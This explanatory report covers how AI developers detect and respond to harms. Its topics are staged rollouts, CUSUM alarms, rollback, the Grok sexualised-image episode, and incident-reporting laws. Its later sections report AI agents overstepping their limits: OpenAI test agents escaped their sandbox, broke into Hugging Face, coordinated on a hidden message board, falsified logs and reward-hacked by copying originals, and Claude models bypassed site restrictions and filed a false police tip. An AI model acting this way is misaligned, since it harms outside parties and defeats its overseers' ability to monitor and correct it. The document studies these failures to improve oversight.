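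The expected number of harms during this time is r·f·N·T, which simplifies to 3/q and so doesn't depend on the rollout share f. Whether a company tests on 1% of its users or on all of them, it should expect about 300 harms if victims report 1% of them, and about six if it learns of half. A small rollout gives the company more time to respond, but only better detection reduces the number of harms that occur before it finds the problem.

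The first users also have to resemble the later ones. A company's own staff are convenient early testers, but they include no children and probably few people in a mental health crisis. Some harms appear only when many people use a product. A photo-altering feature might cause little trouble among a thousand scattered users but a great deal once it becomes a craze.

### Alarms that add up small signs

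Daily complaint counts vary by chance, so staff need a rule for telling a real increase from noise. A fixed limit, such as 22 complaints in a day, catches sudden jumps but misses a smaller rise that persists. Running an ordinary statistical test every day as data accumulate makes false alarms more likely. Ten such tests at the usual 5% level give about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm.

Sequential methods allow for repeated looks. One of the oldest is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for quality control. It keeps a running total S of how far each day's count x exceeds an allowance k:

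S today = max(0, S yesterday + x − k)

The total, S, never falls below zero, so a quiet month does not offset a later bad week. The alarm goes off when S passes a threshold h.

For counts, a standard choice is k = (b − a)/ln(b/a), where a is the normal average number of complaints per day and b is the higher average the company wants to detect. For a rise from 10 to 20, k is 14.4. The example below uses the rounded value k = 14 and h = 15.

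| Day | Complaints | Complaints minus 14 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | −3 | 0 |
| 2 | 9 | −5 | 0 |
| 3 | 17 | +3 | 3 |
| 4 | 19 | +5 | 8 |
| 5 | 16 | +2 | 10 |
| 6 | 20 | +6 | 16 |

The alarm goes off on day 6, four days into the increase. No single day reached the fixed limit of 22.

A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but slower detection. After a rise to 20 complaints a day, the total grows by about 6 a day and takes roughly two and a half days to reach a threshold of h = 15. Doubling h to 30 roughly doubles that wait but cuts the rate of false alarms by far more than half, because the rate falls exponentially as h rises. A company with few staff to check alerts may reasonably accept the longer wait for most complaints and keep a lower threshold for the most serious ones.

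A growing service will receive more complaints even if nothing has gone wrong, so its staff should track complaints per million uses. CUSUM works only on what they have decided to count.

### Monitoring use while protecting privacy

Companies could learn more by reading users' conversations, but people tell chatbots things they would not want a stranger to read. In 2024 Anthropic described Clio, a tool designed to protect their privacy. A language model summarises each conversation, leaving out personal details. Software then groups similar summaries and discards any group small enough to identify someone. Another model writes a description of each remaining group for staff to read.

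This kind of monitoring can reveal uses that nobody thought to look for. But the software discards small groups to protect privacy, which limits detection because a rare and severe harm may well fall into one of them. The privacy protection is also incomplete. Sidhu and colleagues point to research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from supposedly anonymous data.

User reports fill some of the gaps. A thumbs-down click is a poor report because reviewers cannot tell from it whether the answer was dull or dangerous. A button labelled "this could hurt someone" would give them more information, though some people would misuse it. Companies also need a way for outsiders to complain, since the person in an altered photo, or the customer whose details an employee pasted into a chatbot, may have no account on the service that harmed them.

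### Undoing a release

With automatic rollback, engineers choose measures that would reveal a problem and set a limit for each before launch. If any measure crosses its limit, software returns users to the old version without waiting for a meeting. In the example above, shortening the response time from two days to 15 minutes would reduce the harm in that period from 200 cases to about one, even at full release.

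Reversing a release automatically requires a measure that software can read quickly and that rarely gives false alarms. Crashes and failed payments are suitable. Bad advice usually isn't, because a person has to judge it. A company could still halt the rollout automatically and let someone decide whether to reverse it. The old version also has to be ready to take over. OpenAI needed about 24 hours to roll back GPT-4o.

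A rollback stops further harm but cannot undo harm already done, such as the leak of a password or the spread of a picture that thousands of people have copied. It can also upset users who relied on the removed version, as happened when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. A company may therefore hesitate to change a model that users are attached to, even when it is harming some of them.

### Turning failures into tests

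Staff can often check a fix faster by recreating the situation that caused the failure than by waiting for complaints to stop, since most victims never complain. A fault that affects one use in 100,000 may occur once in every ten attempts under the right conditions. If so, after about 30 attempts without a failure, staff can be fairly confident that the fix has reduced the fault in those conditions. Engineers then run the same test on every later version so that the fault doesn't return unnoticed.

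OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a feedback loop of this kind inside OpenAI. The company had given some staff limited, monitored access to a model that can work unattended for very long periods. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. Staff saw unwanted behaviour that existing tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access.

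OpenAI built new tests from the observed failures and trained the model to retain its instructions better during long tasks. It also added a monitor that can pause the work and alert the user. The monitor reviews the whole course of a task, while older controls mostly judged one action at a time. OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. They caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and staff judged everything the safeguards missed to be low in severity. OpenAI then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

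OpenAI also reports that improving the model on tests built from real incidents led to safer behaviour in actual use. This matters because a developer can easily train a model to pass a particular test without fixing the underlying fault. But OpenAI gives no failure rates from before or after the repair, and it chose the cases and graded their severity itself. Replaying the incidents also did not reliably reproduce the original misbehaviour, because the model acts partly at random and OpenAI could not rebuild every situation exactly. The case is good evidence that a small, closely watched release can expose faults that tests miss while few people can be affected, but it is weaker evidence about how well the repair worked.

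### Finding harms in social media posts

People often describe a problem online before, or instead of, reporting it to a company. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, built a system to find such descriptions on Reddit. They collected 5.7 million posts, written between January 2025 and June 2026, from the 1,000 forums where complaints about AI were most common. A language model picked out about 575,000 posts describing harm or worry, summarised them, and sorted them into 12 categories and 47 narrower ones.

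Some of the narrower categories would be hard to find in a company's own records. One is AI agents taking actions nobody approved, such as deleting a user's entire home directory while the user was away. Another is grief for a chatbot that its maker had changed or withdrawn, with about 8,500 posts. Weekly counts of these posts spiked within days of GPT-5 replacing GPT-4o in August 2025, and again within days of OpenAI retiring GPT-4o for good in February 2026.

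The researchers checked the filter on 100 posts, half of which it had marked as harm. Its precision was 0.70, meaning that 70% of the posts it marked described harm, and its recall was 0.97, meaning that it found 97% of the harm posts in the sample. Recall was probably lower across the full collection. The sample figure implies that the filter wrongly rejected about one of the 50 posts it had not marked, or 2%. At that rate, it would have missed about 100,000 harm posts among the roughly 5 million it rejected in the full collection. It correctly found about 400,000, so recall would be nearer 80%. This estimate is very uncertain because it rests on one missed post, but a filter that finds 80% of harm posts would still be useful for noticing that something has changed.

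Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, so the system may be slow to notice harm to other people. Nearly half the posts it found expressed ordinary frustration with a product, usually alongside another complaint. Rowe and colleagues ran it on past posts, so they have shown that the signals were visible within days, but not that a company watching them would have acted sooner. For a company that wants to act, the method is cheap and can also detect harm to people who never used the product.

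### Whether fast releases are more dangerous

A fast feedback loop requires a company to release fixes quickly. Surveys of software teams suggest that quick releases need not cause the extra failures that critics of "move fast and break things" might expect. DORA, a research programme at Google, asks thousands of people each year how often their teams release software, how long a change takes to reach users, how many releases need urgent repair, and how long recovery takes.

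In DORA's 2024 *Accelerate State of DevOps* report, the best-performing teams could release whenever they liked, often several times a day. About 5% of their releases needed urgent repair, and they usually recovered in less than an hour. The lowest-performing teams released between once a month and once every six months. About 40% of their releases needed urgent repair, and recovery took between a week and a month.

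One explanation is that teams that release often make smaller changes, which are easier to check and reverse. But the data only show a correlation. Skilled teams with simple products may easily release quickly and avoid mistakes, in which case a struggling team would gain nothing by speeding up. The two middle groups also break the pattern, since the faster one had a failure rate of 20% and the slower one 10%. DORA also found that teams that used AI more had somewhat less stable releases, and suggested that AI might be leading them to make larger changes.

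DORA's surveys mostly concern failures that engineers notice, such as a service going down. A chatbot can encourage a delusion while the service runs normally, so the results are a reason to invest in quick repair but not to believe that frequent releases of AI models are safe.

### Grok and the altered photos

Starting in December 2025, all users of X, Elon Musk's social network, could create and edit images with Grok, a chatbot made by his company xAI. They could reply to a stranger's photo and ask Grok to change it, and Grok's account would post the result publicly. Many asked it to undress women, and some asked it to do the same to children.

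| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 29 December | X presented users with a feature for altering real photos. |
| 31 December | Musk posted a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and interest surged. |
| 5 January | Outside researchers published a first analysis, and Britain's online safety regulator contacted X. |
| 8 or 9 January | X limited image creation to paying users. |
| 12 January | The British regulator opened a formal investigation. |
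| 14 January | X restricted edits that put real people in revealing clothing. |

In the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted the images using data from a company that collects posts on X. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the next nine, about 14 times as many. The reporters ran 525,000 of these through two AI models, one to find women and one to find sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated conservatively that 41%, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

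The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok made over a slightly longer period. It classed 12,995 as sexualised and from this estimated a total of about 3 million, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* puts that at 190 a minute for 11 days.

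The Center also found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, from which it estimated a total of about 23,000. Given sampling error, the true figure could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes in judging age could move it further. The two groups also used different definitions. The Center counted pictures of people in underwear or swimwear, as well as sexual poses. Neither group checked whether the people shown were real or had consented, so the number of victims is unknown, but even a small fraction of these totals would be abuse on a very large scale.

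The harm grew large even though people detected it quickly. The images were public, and victims were complaining directly to Grok's account. By 5 January, AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) had analysed more than 20,000 images and 50,000 requests. It found that 53% of the images showed people in minimal clothing and 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. Ofcom (2026), the British regulator, contacted X the same day and gave it until 9 January to explain what it was doing to protect users.

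At the Center's average rate of about 270,000 sexualised images a day, about 800,000 more would have appeared in the three days between that analysis and the first restriction. Meanwhile, on 6 January, X's head of product announced that engagement, the company's usual measure of success, was the highest in its history. The announcement didn't mention the images.

A staged rollout would probably have worked unusually well here. Since victims could see the pictures and complain at once, even a 1% release would have revealed the problem within a day or so, after users had made perhaps a few thousand images instead of millions. The number might have been even lower, because the craze depended on users seeing each other's images.

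X first limited the feature to fewer users without changing what it could do. The number of images fell considerably, according to Conger and colleagues. Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* dates this restriction to 9 January and the technical limits on undressing people to 14 January, more than two weeks after the feature appeared. Grok's account then largely refused to put women in bikinis, but would still put them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The limits did not cover Grok's separate app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private.

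Stopping new images also did not remove the old ones. Engadget reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still online on 15 January. In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit AI-generated material still on the Grok platform.

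xAI, which has since become SpaceX Super Intelligence, says that it promptly tightened its protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. Virginia and Oregon dispute this in lawsuits filed on 23 November 2026. As Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, reports, Virginia argues that the company left out safeguards that most of its competitors use, and that restricting the tool to subscribers "simply made that generation profitable". It also cites Grok's published standing instructions, which told it to "assume good intent". No court has ruled on these claims, but the instructions are consistent with a company that had decided to allow more than its rivals did, and that would have had to reverse that decision to fix the problem.

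The company may also have had few people to respond. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites a report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025. European law requires X to assess the risks of its service every year, and Vergnolle found that X had not assessed Grok in any of its three risk reports.

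Governments have moved more slowly than X did. Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans in January, but the European Commission's investigation was still unresolved in early December 2026. Britain's regulator, Ofcom, had also reached no findings when it last updated its case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), on 14 October. Its investigation had narrowed to X's duties on illegal content and could end in a fine of up to 10% of the company's worldwide revenue. A European ban on AI systems that make non-consensual sexual images took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Vergnolle doubts that new rules will achieve much while regulators don't enforce the existing ones.

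## Warnings that were seen but did not stop the system

X left Grok's image feature running for days after researchers and victims had shown what people were doing with it. Many feedback loops fail after someone has seen the signal, because nobody with authority understands it or because the people who do understand it let the system continue. A warning does not shorten the detection time if it reaches only people who cannot act on it.

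OpenAI has documented one such failure in unusual detail. In July 2026, its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This happened during an internal test with reduced safeguards, not in a released product. OpenAI staff had seen related behaviour about six weeks earlier.

### The signals before the Hugging Face intrusion

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can find and use weaknesses in software. To find out the most a model could do for an attacker, OpenAI ran the test without the filters and standing instructions that restrain its public products. It intended the agents (copies of a model working through tasks with software tools) to have no access to the internet or to one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of what followed to an unreleased research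 model and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took credentials, four private code repositories and a limited amount of internal data. They also gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, though OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

The dates below come mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published alongside that account.

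| Date in 2026 | What people saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. | Training and testing continued. |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found agents using the message board. | On-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. |
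| 4–6 July | Heavy agent activity knocked out an internal server. Responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. | Staff rebuilt the server and blocked the weaknesses they had found. |
| 7 July | | OpenAI resumed the tests. |
| 8–13 July | OpenAI did not notice that agents were back on the internet from 8 July and inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 July. | |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face disclosed that someone had broken in. | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the intruder had reached its data. |
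| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI. | Responders began to stop the tests. |
| 20 July | OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to the break-in. | It told Hugging Face, and disclosed its role publicly the next day. |

OpenAI discovered partly by accident that it was responsible. According to Willison (2026), who reconstructed the events from a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference, staff asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that the agents had obtained, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because an attacker had used them.

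Even after the final alert, at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, responders did not begin to stop the tests until 17:37. The agents read the 956 secrets in between.

### Why the tests continued

Several groups at OpenAI each knew part of what was happening. One team had seen the message board in late May, and responders found it again on 27 June. But OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for the response in early July, just over a week later, did not know about the board or what it meant that agents were communicating.

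Splitting the evidence is harmful because several weak signs can together be strong evidence. Suppose staff initially put the odds that agents are on course to break into another company at 1 to 50. They then find three independent signs, each five times as likely to appear if the agents are on that course than if they are not. Each sign multiplies the odds by five, so all three together raise them to 5 to 2 in favor.

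| Signs known | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 50 | 2% |
| One | 5 to 50 | 9% |
| Two | 25 to 50 | 33% |
| Three | 125 to 50 | 71% |

If a pause costs C, and the break-in it would prevent costs D, then pausing at probability p is worthwhile when

pD > C, or p > C/D

Suppose a break-in is ten times as bad as a pause, so the threshold for stopping is 10%. Three teams that each know of one sign will put the probability at 9% and continue, and each will be right given what it knows. Someone who knew of all three signs would stop the test. These numbers are invented, and the real signs were related to one another, so together they were weaker evidence than the table suggests. But a company can still ignore a strong warning without any one person making an obvious mistake.

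The on-call staff in June apparently had no clear threshold for escalating a problem. OpenAI had an incident response plan, but it did not start to define which kinds of model behaviour require escalation, or what staff must do at each level of severity, until after the break-in. Without such rules, whoever is on duty has to decide whether a strange result justifies interrupting other people's work.

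The alerts were also easy to read as ordinary technical faults. An agent that scans a network during a hacking test may appear to be just doing its task. When staff found a compromised server in July, they followed normal security practice by removing the credentials, blocking the weaknesses and telling the software's maker. This was competent work, but it did not establish why the models had attacked the server or whether they would try again. Agents found another way to reach the internet within about a day of the tests resuming.

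METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, has called on companies to log such incidents systematically. For the serious ones, it wants them to investigate the "motives" behind the behaviour and how training and deployment produced them, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR has documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies, so staff who treat each new one as an isolated fault are probably missing a pattern.

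A schedule can also distort the decision to pause a test. Only the team running the test loses time and misses deadlines if it pauses, while much of the damage from a break-in falls on others. If the team counts only a fifth of the damage, its threshold for pausing rises from 10% to 50%, and even someone who knew of two of the three signs would continue. OpenAI has not said that deadlines influenced its decisions in June and July, so this part of the explanation is conjecture. Still, it resumed testing two days after finding that someone had administrator control of its server, and it had overruled uneasy expert testers before the GPT-4o update of April 2025.

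### The shortcuts that training had rewarded

OpenAI's investigation also found earlier warning signs in the research model's training records. The model wrote out its reasoning as it worked, and after the incident staff used automated monitors to search those records. They found that during one training run the model had increasingly probed systems it should not have touched, especially when the tools it was supposed to use were missing or broken. The more serious forms of unauthorised communication between agents also became more common.

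Training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around a task's restrictions. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it exactly and received a high reward. The reward used a successful result as a proxy for skill, so it did not distinguish between writing the program and copying it. OpenAI concludes only that such rewards may have contributed to what the model did in July. That caution is reasonable, since nobody has retrained the model without those rewards to compare.

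The test gave the model more reason to look for shortcuts. It included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of these may be impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer they were allowed to work. OpenAI had trained them to keep trying, and few gave up.

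### Claude on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes similar but much milder incidents. For example, Claude models submitted a sensitive form on a real website and got around a restriction to reach data that required payment or a token. Some of the sites belonged to American federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It judged the real-world impact minimal, but outsiders cannot fully check this because Anthropic withheld many details to protect the organisations.

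On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police site, indicating on a form that it might have information about the killing, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic had assigned the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The tip was marked as spam in the site's records, and nobody forwarded it to the police.

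Police first heard of the false tip when Anthropic contacted them on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). Landymore's *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (2026) reports that the police objected to the delay. They also pointed out that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families and investigators working to secure answers". A spam filter that Anthropic didn't control had kept the tip from wasting a detective's time or doing more serious harm.

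This failure differed partly from OpenAI's, because there is no public evidence that anyone at Anthropic saw the false tip in July and let it pass. But the company had a broader warning by 30 July, when it disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems in three incidents during hacking tests. In August it found a fourth incident, from the previous January, which its first search had missed.

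Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) traces all four incidents to tests built by one outside partner. Claude had been told it was in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic could therefore have seen the problem as a fault in one partner's set-up. But the task that led to the false tip sent the model to real web pages on purpose, so it did not depend on such an error.

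Anthropic tightened its controls in stages. On 31 August it described a new monitor for models that try to break out of a test or unexpectedly reach the internet. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that by October the company had suspended live web access for its internal evaluations. The suspension prevents models from accessing outsiders' websites during those tests, whether or not a monitor flags the action as harmful. But staff also learn less about how a model behaves on the live web, where customers will use it.

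Anthropic attributes most of the cases it reported in October to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task. OpenAI used the same word for its own agents. The two rival companies found similar behavior within three months of each other, which makes it harder to dismiss either set of incidents as an artifact of one test.

### How far hindsight excuses the decisions

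People who know how events turned out tend to overestimate how predictable they were. OpenAI appeals to this tendency in its technical report, writing that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

The defence is partly persuasive. No company can stop all its work every time it gets an odd result, and in June nobody had seen a group of AI agents break into another company on its own initiative. OpenAI has not said how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless. If there were hundreds, the 27 June alert may have looked routine.

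Hindsight also makes some proposed remedies look better than they are. OpenAI says the monitors it now uses to read models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI improved its monitoring methods during the investigation using what it learned about this incident, and a monitor usually does well on a case its designers have studied. This result is weaker evidence that the monitors would catch a different kind of misbehaviour.

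Even on the facts available at the time, there was a strong case against continuing. The responders on 27 June correctly identified the test, the message board and the agents' use of an internal server to move through the network. In May, staff had seen agents reach the internet when OpenAI's rules forbade it. Staff could have recognised that agents were breaking the limits of the test, and asked for a pause until someone understood why, without predicting the attack on Hugging Face.

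OpenAI's own summary, published on the same day as the technical report, supports this reading. The company wrote that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", a stronger admission than "could have", and acknowledged that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings had contributed to the incident. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* goes a little further and reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them.

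The rise in misbehaviour during training is a harder case, because it was visible in the records but staff had to search a vast number of them, with improved monitors, to measure it. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, argues that the rise "was not that hidden", since the models were probing their surroundings and contacting each other more and more often. The better criticism is that OpenAI did not run its tools for reading models' reasoning on these hacking tests, although it had them before the incident and used them on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents. It had removed the usual safeguards from a test of dangerous abilities without adding closer observation.

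Anthropic needs the hindsight defence less for the tip itself, which it apparently failed to notice. Its weakness was in searching, as its first search for break-ins covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a relevant set, which staff came across only while gathering material for METR.

### Making a warning binding

A warning is binding if someone has to make a decision in response and the system stops if nobody does. OpenAI's tests in June and July instead continued unless somebody argued for stopping them.

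For its most serious alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish that the alert is false. It aims to notify them within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting worrying behaviour, and they then have another 30 minutes to check the alert. Some alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, page someone at any hour, and that person may end the experiment. On 19 July, a pause within 30 minutes of the alert would have come about two hours before the agents read OpenAI's secrets.

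The rule might also have stopped the run in June, when responders had already confirmed the alert was real. But it applies only to alerts that someone has rated most serious, and a responder who thought network scanning was normal in a hacking test might have rated this one lower and let the run continue. Companies therefore have to list triggers in advance, in terms that need little interpretation. "An agent has reached the internet in a test that forbids it" is a good trigger because staff can check it without guessing what the agent will do next.

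Each warning also needs a named owner who must find out whether other teams have seen something similar. At OpenAI, an owner for the May observation might have connected it to the June alert. OpenAI has promised to specify which teams must take part in a response, who may pause or isolate a system, and who may approve a restart. When it published these plans in August, it was still working out many details, including the triggers.

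People on duty must also be able to stop a run without asking the managers whose schedule depends on it. In Toyota's car factories, any worker who sees a defect can pull a cord to call a team leader, and the line stops if they can't fix the problem in the allotted time. The worker doesn't need permission or proof that the defect is serious. An AI company could fairly easily do the same for a single test, provided it doesn't punish people for false alarms.

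The authority to stop a system is of little use if the controls are slow. OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in on 20 July but did not report until 23 July that it had shut down all work involving that family of models. Six days later it found and shut down another copy. It is now building tools that let responders halt every run of a particular test or agent at once. It also wants software to end a test if the people it pages do not answer.

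Strict rules will cause false alarms, and Anthropic's second search gives an idea of how many. The company scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. This scan flagged 9.2 million, and Claude's closer review of those found only the four incidents that staff already knew about. If every flag had stopped a test, Anthropic would have stopped 2.3 million tests for each serious incident. Much of that internet access was presumably legitimate, so a real stop rule would be narrower, but it would still need a second check before a flag halted a test.

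The less a company would lose by stopping, the less evidence it should require. By the formula above, a halt that loses a tenth as much is worthwhile at a tenth of the probability. Ending one agent's task loses very little, so software can do it on fairly weak evidence. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new monitor that works this way. It blocks the suspicious action, ends the task and alerts a person. Halting a large training run can waste weeks of expensive computing, so a person should usually decide, by a set deadline.

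A company also needs conditions for starting again. In early July, OpenAI repaired the server and resumed testing without having explained the agents' behaviour. It was much more cautious after the break-in, when it paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release, moved staff to security and safety work, and delayed the release of Astra until September. It now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or tests. It is also expanding the graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task and stopping safely. In late August, its largest planned training run was still on hold while staff used smaller runs to check the models' behaviour and the new safeguards.

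## Incident reports, regulators and courts

A company can act only on harm that it learns about, and many of the people an AI system hurts have no dealings with its maker. Robodebt's victims, for example, did not choose the software that calculated their debts. In July 2026 Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion by OpenAI's agents days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test, according to KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster. A company may learn about a reasonable share of the harm to its customers but almost none of the harm to everyone else.

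Bereaved parents are more likely to talk to a coroner, a journalist or a lawyer than to click a feedback button. Regulators can also combine information from several companies. If five developers each see two cases of the same fault, each may put them down to chance, but a regulator that receives all ten may see a pattern. Feedback from these outside bodies is much slower than a company's own. A mandatory report can take days or weeks, and a lawsuit usually takes years.

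### What developers must report

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers must report a "critical safety incident", which means any of the following:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
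- A "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm. The law reserves this term for dangers on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

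The report can be very short. According to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, it must include a date, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether the developer was using the model internally. The reports are exempt from public records requests, but from 2027 the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) must give the legislature an anonymised summary each year. Members of the public can also report incidents through a portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. According to McGuireWoods (2025), only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

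New York's RAISE Act copies California's definition but gives developers much less time to report, only 72 hours. The limit starts when the developer determines that an incident has happened, or learns enough to reasonably believe so, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The state is still staffing the new oversight office, which got its first full-time employee in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). In November the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has passed a similar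 law with the same definition.

The European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident more broadly, to include any death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or breach of fundamental rights that an AI system causes "directly or indirectly". Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report these incidents to national authorities. But the EU has postponed its main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, so Article 73 will probably have little effect before then. Article 55 already requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets deadlines for these reports.

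| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in the 24-hour cases | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Department of Financial Services, or a suitable authority in the 24-hour cases | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
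| EU, Article 73 | Main high-risk rules postponed | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | National authorities | Set by each country |
| EU, Article 55 | In force | "Without undue delay"; the code allows 2 to 15 days | AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The American state laws leave out most of the severe harms in the earlier sections because the drafters were worried about catastrophes. A teenager's suicide after months of talking to a chatbot does not obviously count as a loss of control, and the laws do not cover a flood of sexualised images. A separate California law on companion chatbots, SB 243, lets injured people sue and, starting in July 2027, will require operators to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services.

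Congress has not passed an equivalent federal law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, three major proposals before Congress in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would do the most for outside victims because it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

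### The break-in that fell below the threshold

The Hugging Face break-in was an early test of SB 53. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) had explained why this was likely. Nobody was injured, so only the clause on deception could apply, and all of its several conditions must be met. The agents had certainly got around OpenAI's restrictions, but it was unclear in July whether they had tried to hide this. It was harder still to argue that a break-in with little financial damage showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

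Arnold and Llerena object that the law requires a report only once the developer knows whether a model was deceptive and what that implies about catastrophic risk, even though the report would help people find this out. Later events support them. In late August, after the hearing, outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs, which is much better evidence of deception than the state had when it gave its view.

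The public has those findings only because OpenAI let the investigators in, but the company limited their work. They could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the first warning in late May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated. A regulator would most want answers to those questions, and California's attorney general has since opened an investigation.

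A legal duty to report would not have made the public disclosure faster, because OpenAI announced its role the day after discovering it and SB 53 would have allowed 15 days. These deadlines run from discovery, so they don't shorten the time a company takes to discover a problem. A duty matters more when a company would prefer to stay silent, and for incidents that never become news. In September, Reuters connected OpenAI to an undisclosed incident in May, in which agents had taken over a German website. Mission Local notes that SB 53 did not cover that incident either.

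*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported in August that the company had asked the state to strengthen the law. A month later, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered new safety rules that revive parts of SB 1047, a tougher bill he had vetoed in 2024, according to *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (LAist, 2026). SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits. Its sponsor, Scott Wiener, who is not a neutral judge, believes it would have covered the break-in.

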